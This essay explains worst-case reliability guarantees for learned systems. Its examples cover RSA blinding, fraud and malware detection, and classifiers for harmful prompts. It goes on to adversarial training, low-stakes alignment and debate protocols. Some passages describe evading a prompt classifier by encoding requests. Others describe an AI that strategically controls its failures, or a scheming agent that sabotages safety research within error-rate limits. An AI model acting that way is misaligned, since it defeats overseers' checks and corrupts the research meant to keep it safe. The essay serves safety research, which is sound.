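To decrypt a message c, RSA software computes c^d modulo N, where d is secret. Anyone can reverse this by raising the result to the public exponent e, which gives c again. The software can therefore hide c from its own decryption routine by drawing a random r, running the routine on c·r^e, and dividing the result by r, since (c·r^e)^d = c^d·r.

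For example, take N = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and c = 2, with all arithmetic modulo 33. With r = 5, r^e is 26 and c·r^e is 19. The routine computes 19^7, which is 13. Dividing by 5 gives 29, which equals 2^7. The software can check this answer by computing 29^3, which is 2.

With the usual public exponent of 65,537, this check takes 17 multiplications, while a decryption takes thousands. The software can try again with a new r whenever the check fails, so it needs neither a majority vote nor a low error rate. The hiding and the check must not use the faulty decryption code, but a slower and simpler routine can do these few multiplications.

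An attack on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shows why rare arithmetic errors matter. In *Practical realisation and elimination of an ECC-related software bug attack*, Brumley, Barbosa and colleagues (2012) exploited a flaw in version 0.9.8g. They could recover a server's full private key with 633 queries, choosing each one based on earlier answers. The server multiplied a curve point P, sent by the other side, by its secret number s. Multiplication by s is linear, so a server could instead draw a random point R and compute s(P + R) − sR. Neither P + R nor R by itself depends on P, so an attacker could no longer choose P to trigger the flaw.

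Modular arithmetic thus meets all seven requirements, although hiding P doubles the computation, which can be a problem. But nobody needs a trained model for this task, because exact algorithms exist. A proof that the code is correct covers every input without slowing the code down.

### Fraud scores that are nearly linear

The mitigator for nearly linear labels comes closest to a reduction for fraud scoring. It fails mainly on the second requirement, because it needs uniformly random inputs on a line through x*.

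Suppose a bank describes each payment by its amount, the age of the account, the number of earlier purchases, the country and the type of shop. No value lies halfway between France and Brazil, or between a bakery and a car dealer. Even for the numerical features, a random point is often impossible, such as a three-day-old account with 4,000 earlier purchases. The bank measured its model's accuracy on real payments, so it doesn't know how accurate the model is on impossible ones. It can't find out, because a payment that never took place was neither honest nor fraudulent and so has no correct label.

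The bank could fix the country and the type of shop and apply the mitigator only to the features that vary smoothly. But then the model has to be accurate within each combination of country and shop type. With 200 countries and 50 types of shop, there are 10,000 such groups. Confirming an error rate below 1% in every group takes about 300 labelled payments per group, or three million in total. If the groups are equally large, a model with an overall error rate of 0.01% could still be wrong on every payment in one of them, and a fraudster can choose that group.

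### Malware and inputs built to deceive

Malware detection fails on the first three requirements. Defining "malicious" wouldn't be enough to make a full reduction possible. Suppose everyone agrees to call a program malicious if some input makes it delete the user's files. Suppose also that two programs each contain an encrypted block of code, which they decrypt and run when someone sends them the key. The block deletes the user's files in one program and prints a greeting in the other.

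If the encryption is secure, no efficient detector can tell the two programs apart noticeably better than by guessing. Suppose an efficient detector were accurate on ordinary files, and an efficient reduction used it to classify any file. Together they would classify both programs correctly, which would break the encryption. So the detector and the reduction can't both exist.

The same argument applies whenever attackers can build inputs that are much harder than typical ones. A full self-reduction to typical inputs would make every input about as easy as a typical one, apart from the extra queries needed. A defender could avoid the problem by labeling every program with encrypted code malicious, but this would also block many games and other commercial programs that use encryption to prevent copying.

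A partial reduction may still work against attackers who can only make certain changes. Suppose an attacker disguises a malicious program by renaming its variables and functions. The defender can replace every name with a random one before running the detector. The new names don't change what the program does, so the correct label stays the same, and the randomized program has the same distribution whatever names the attacker chose.

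The defender can use existing labels to measure the detector's accuracy on test files with random names. If the overall error rate is 0.1%, at most 0.3% of the files can have an error rate above one third across random names, because otherwise the average would be higher. For the other 99.7%, a majority vote over many random renamings is almost certain to be right, whatever names the attacker picks. The guarantee is worst-case over names but average-case over programs, so an attacker who can write a new program may still find one in the remaining 0.3%.

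A reduction that randomizes the input works only if the random change erases the attacker's choice. If the attacker adds useless data to the end of a file, adding more random data leaves the attacker's data in place. The defender would have to remove that data, which requires knowing that it is useless.

### A classifier for harmful prompts

Many developers place a classifier in front of a language model to block harmful requests. Whether a request is harmful can depend on who makes it and why. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about the lethal dose of a medicine in the same words. Even when it is clear whether a prompt should be labelled harmful, no known rule derives its label from the labels of other prompts.

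Deceptive prompts are also harder than typical ones, as the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests showed. An attacker can encode a request so that decoding it takes a long calculation. If the language model has enough computing power to decode the request and the classifier doesn't, the classifier can't identify the request.

Partial reductions are possible here too. Converting unusual characters and spacing to a standard form removes any advantage an attacker gains from them. Rewording is harder to handle, but the defender could use another model to rephrase each prompt at random before passing it to the classifier. Suppose the classifier flags 99% of the rephrasings of a plainly worded harmful request. If the probability of any set of rephrasings differs by at most 30 percentage points between that request and the attacker's version, the classifier still flags at least 69% of the rephrasings of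 the attacker's version.

The defender would need to prove such a limit for every wording. The rephrasing model is itself trained, so an attacker can look for wordings that the model copies unchanged or misunderstands. Its ability to remove disguises is therefore another average-case property unless someone proves otherwise.

### Training against the worst failures

Where no reduction exists, developers can try to find and remove a model's worst failures directly. Paul Christiano discussed several ways to do this in 2018. One is to train a second model, the adversary, to search for inputs on which the first model fails catastrophically, and then train the first model on those inputs.

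Christiano illustrated the main difficulty by supposing that the N-th failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of searching would then uncover 24 failures, and doubling the effort would add only one more. A billion copies of the model in use for a year would run into about 30 failures that the search had missed.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops the idea of making the adversary's task easier by letting it change some of the model's internal computation instead of having to find an input. For example, no efficient search will find a valid signature for the signature backdoor in the bank's loan model, but an adversary could set the result of the signature check to "valid" and see the model approve a bad loan. This doesn't help against backdoors that remain undetectable even to someone who reads the weights, and an adversary with too much freedom can make any model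 fail by putting it into a state that no input could produce.

Another option is verification, which looks for a proof that no input leads to a catastrophe. Since nobody can write down a full definition of "catastrophe", Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification. Verification could then show that a fast model never does anything the slow one would reject. A critic objected that verification methods usually query the specification far more often than training does, which is a problem if each query is slow. Christiano replied that the overhead might be small if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. This remains speculative for large models.

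These proposals have a narrower aim than security in the usual sense. Christiano wanted to rule out failures in which a system competently pursues a goal nobody intended. He did not think it necessary or possible to eliminate every case in which a model handles an unfamiliar input badly, even if an outside attacker benefits. A malware detector that misses a disguised file fails in this second way.

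Developers may not be able to rely on general progress in AI to make models robust either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that safety researchers had often expected robustness to improve naturally as models became more capable. The defeats of superhuman Go programs suggest that robustness may continue to lag behind average performance.

### Making single errors affordable

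A user can try to arrange things so that no single error is ruinous, instead of preventing every error. In the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the problem of making AI safe into judging a system's actions correctly and avoiding catastrophes. Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* (2021) isolates the first part by assuming that only a system's average behaviour over a long time matters.

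Suppose a system makes T decisions, a single decision can change the outcome by at most ρ, and developers can retrain the system on its mistakes after k further decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to be at most about

ρk√T.

If ρ is $100, k is 1,000 and T is 100 million, this comes to $1 billion, or $10 per decision, ignoring constant factors. After 10 billion decisions, the average falls to $1. Retraining ten times as often divides both averages by ten.

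A bound of this kind can hold even when an attacker chooses every input. For convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a local minimum, the standard theorem for online learning allows an adversary to choose each new loss after seeing the current model. The guarantee is therefore worst-case over sequences of inputs but average-case over the decisions in a sequence.

In the earlier example, a fraudster's 1,000 misread invoices cost a company $5 million over a year. If the company notices the errors and retrains its model every day, a trick that the new model learns to recognise costs the company only about $14,000, one day's share of that loss. The fraudster then has to find a new trick.

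The approach has several weaknesses:

- The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them in practice, provided that the intended behaviour is easy enough to learn.
- Developers must be able to tell good decisions from bad ones. A company that never notices a misread invoice can't retrain its model on it.
- In many security tasks, ρ is too large. One malicious file can give an attacker control of a whole network, after which retraining the detector is too late.
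- Small decisions can add up to serious harm. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

A reader argues in a review of the essay that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem. Even if that is right, the assumption excludes the cases in which a single chosen input can do lasting damage.

### Who chooses the failures?

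In 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a research agenda for proving that training will produce honest systems if it has enough data, computing power and good human feedback. Such proofs usually guarantee success in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. Learning theorists normally treat the remaining cases as randomly distributed, but the institute points out that a sufficiently advanced model "could strategically control the failures", which would put the model itself in the attacker's role.

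*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) tries to deal with this for an AI agent that does safety research in an isolated data centre and might sabotage that research by producing false papers. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Nobody can predict which errors human judges will miss, so the sketch assumes that every error has the worst possible effect, as if the agent were a "maximally competent schemer". It then argues that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the error rate allows.

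Suppose a project takes 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The agent makes 10 errors per project on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 50 in one project is below one in 10^18. But an agent with the same error rate could behave perfectly in 999 projects and badly in every action of the thousandth.

The sketch relies on continual retraining to keep the error rate low throughout, and on resetting the data centre between projects to stop errors accumulating. Retraining helps only if it happens before the agent has taken 50 bad actions. By the sketch's own account, its argument doesn't work where a few errors can cause great harm, and is "not strong with current techniques".

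For such settings, the agenda suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single output is acted on alone. This helps if errors are independent, but outputs from one model on one input may share the same error. Querying different inputs instead, as a self-corrector does, requires a rule for combining the answers.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists related open problems, including how to restrict what a system can do in the ε cases, let it abstain without losing too much useful work, and bound the harm an attacker can cause as a function of the attacker's power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to the approach more generally, because alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

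### A debate that works for every question

The sketch depends on debate to produce honest answers. In a recursive debate, one model, Alice, splits a claim into smaller claims, and another, Bob, picks one to examine further. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

A dishonest Alice can exploit the difficulty of finding an error. Suppose she claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but to show which interval contains a factor, he would have to factor the number. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

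*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is, and Alice has to identify where his estimates are wrong. Under certain conditions, if training reaches an equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. This accuracy is an average over a distribution of questions, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed was unavoidable.

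In October 2026, four of the same researchers found a protocol with a guarantee for each individual question. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe each round as follows:

1. Alice splits the claim into q smaller claims and gives an answer to each. A rule that everyone accepted in advance must derive the original claim from these answers.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the answers. If a number called the fractional block sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, Alice loses.
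3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that claim.

After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice loses if her answer is wrong.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so checking one at random finds a wrong answer at least a quarter of the time. The sensitivity is about 4. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong answer can reverse the result, and the sensitivity is 50. Her argument about prime numbers fails for the same reason, because it depends on every interval being free of factors.

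If Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever her strategy and whoever chose the question. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/64. Repeating the debate 585 times reduces the chance that she never loses to 1 in 10,000, while checking every branch would take 970,299 judgements. With ten rounds, reducing the chance to the same level would take nearly ten million debates. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that can only use human judgement as a black box can do much better.

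The protocol therefore removes the ε for questions that a user puts through enough debates, but it rejects correct answers if Alice can't find a sufficiently stable argument for them. If developers use debates only to train a model, the model may still make errors afterwards. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, but they have to learn it in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an experimental study of debate as a source of training rewards, does not test whether the full argument for safety holds.

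The guarantee also assumes that people judge every final question correctly. Alice decides how to split the claims, so she influences which questions people have to judge. If they are wrong about 1% of questions, she can try to build her argument from that 1%. Human judgement therefore needs a worst-case guarantee too, and it has no known random self-reduction. Stronger interactive proofs, such as the one for the permanent, use the algebraic structure of the function they check. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement.

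UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists systematic human error among the open problems. In a comment on the institute's agenda, Geoffrey Irving outlines a possible protocol for handling it. The protocol would assume that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions, then check whether errors on a suitably chosen set of that size could reverse the result. If they could, it would report that the answer is uncertain.
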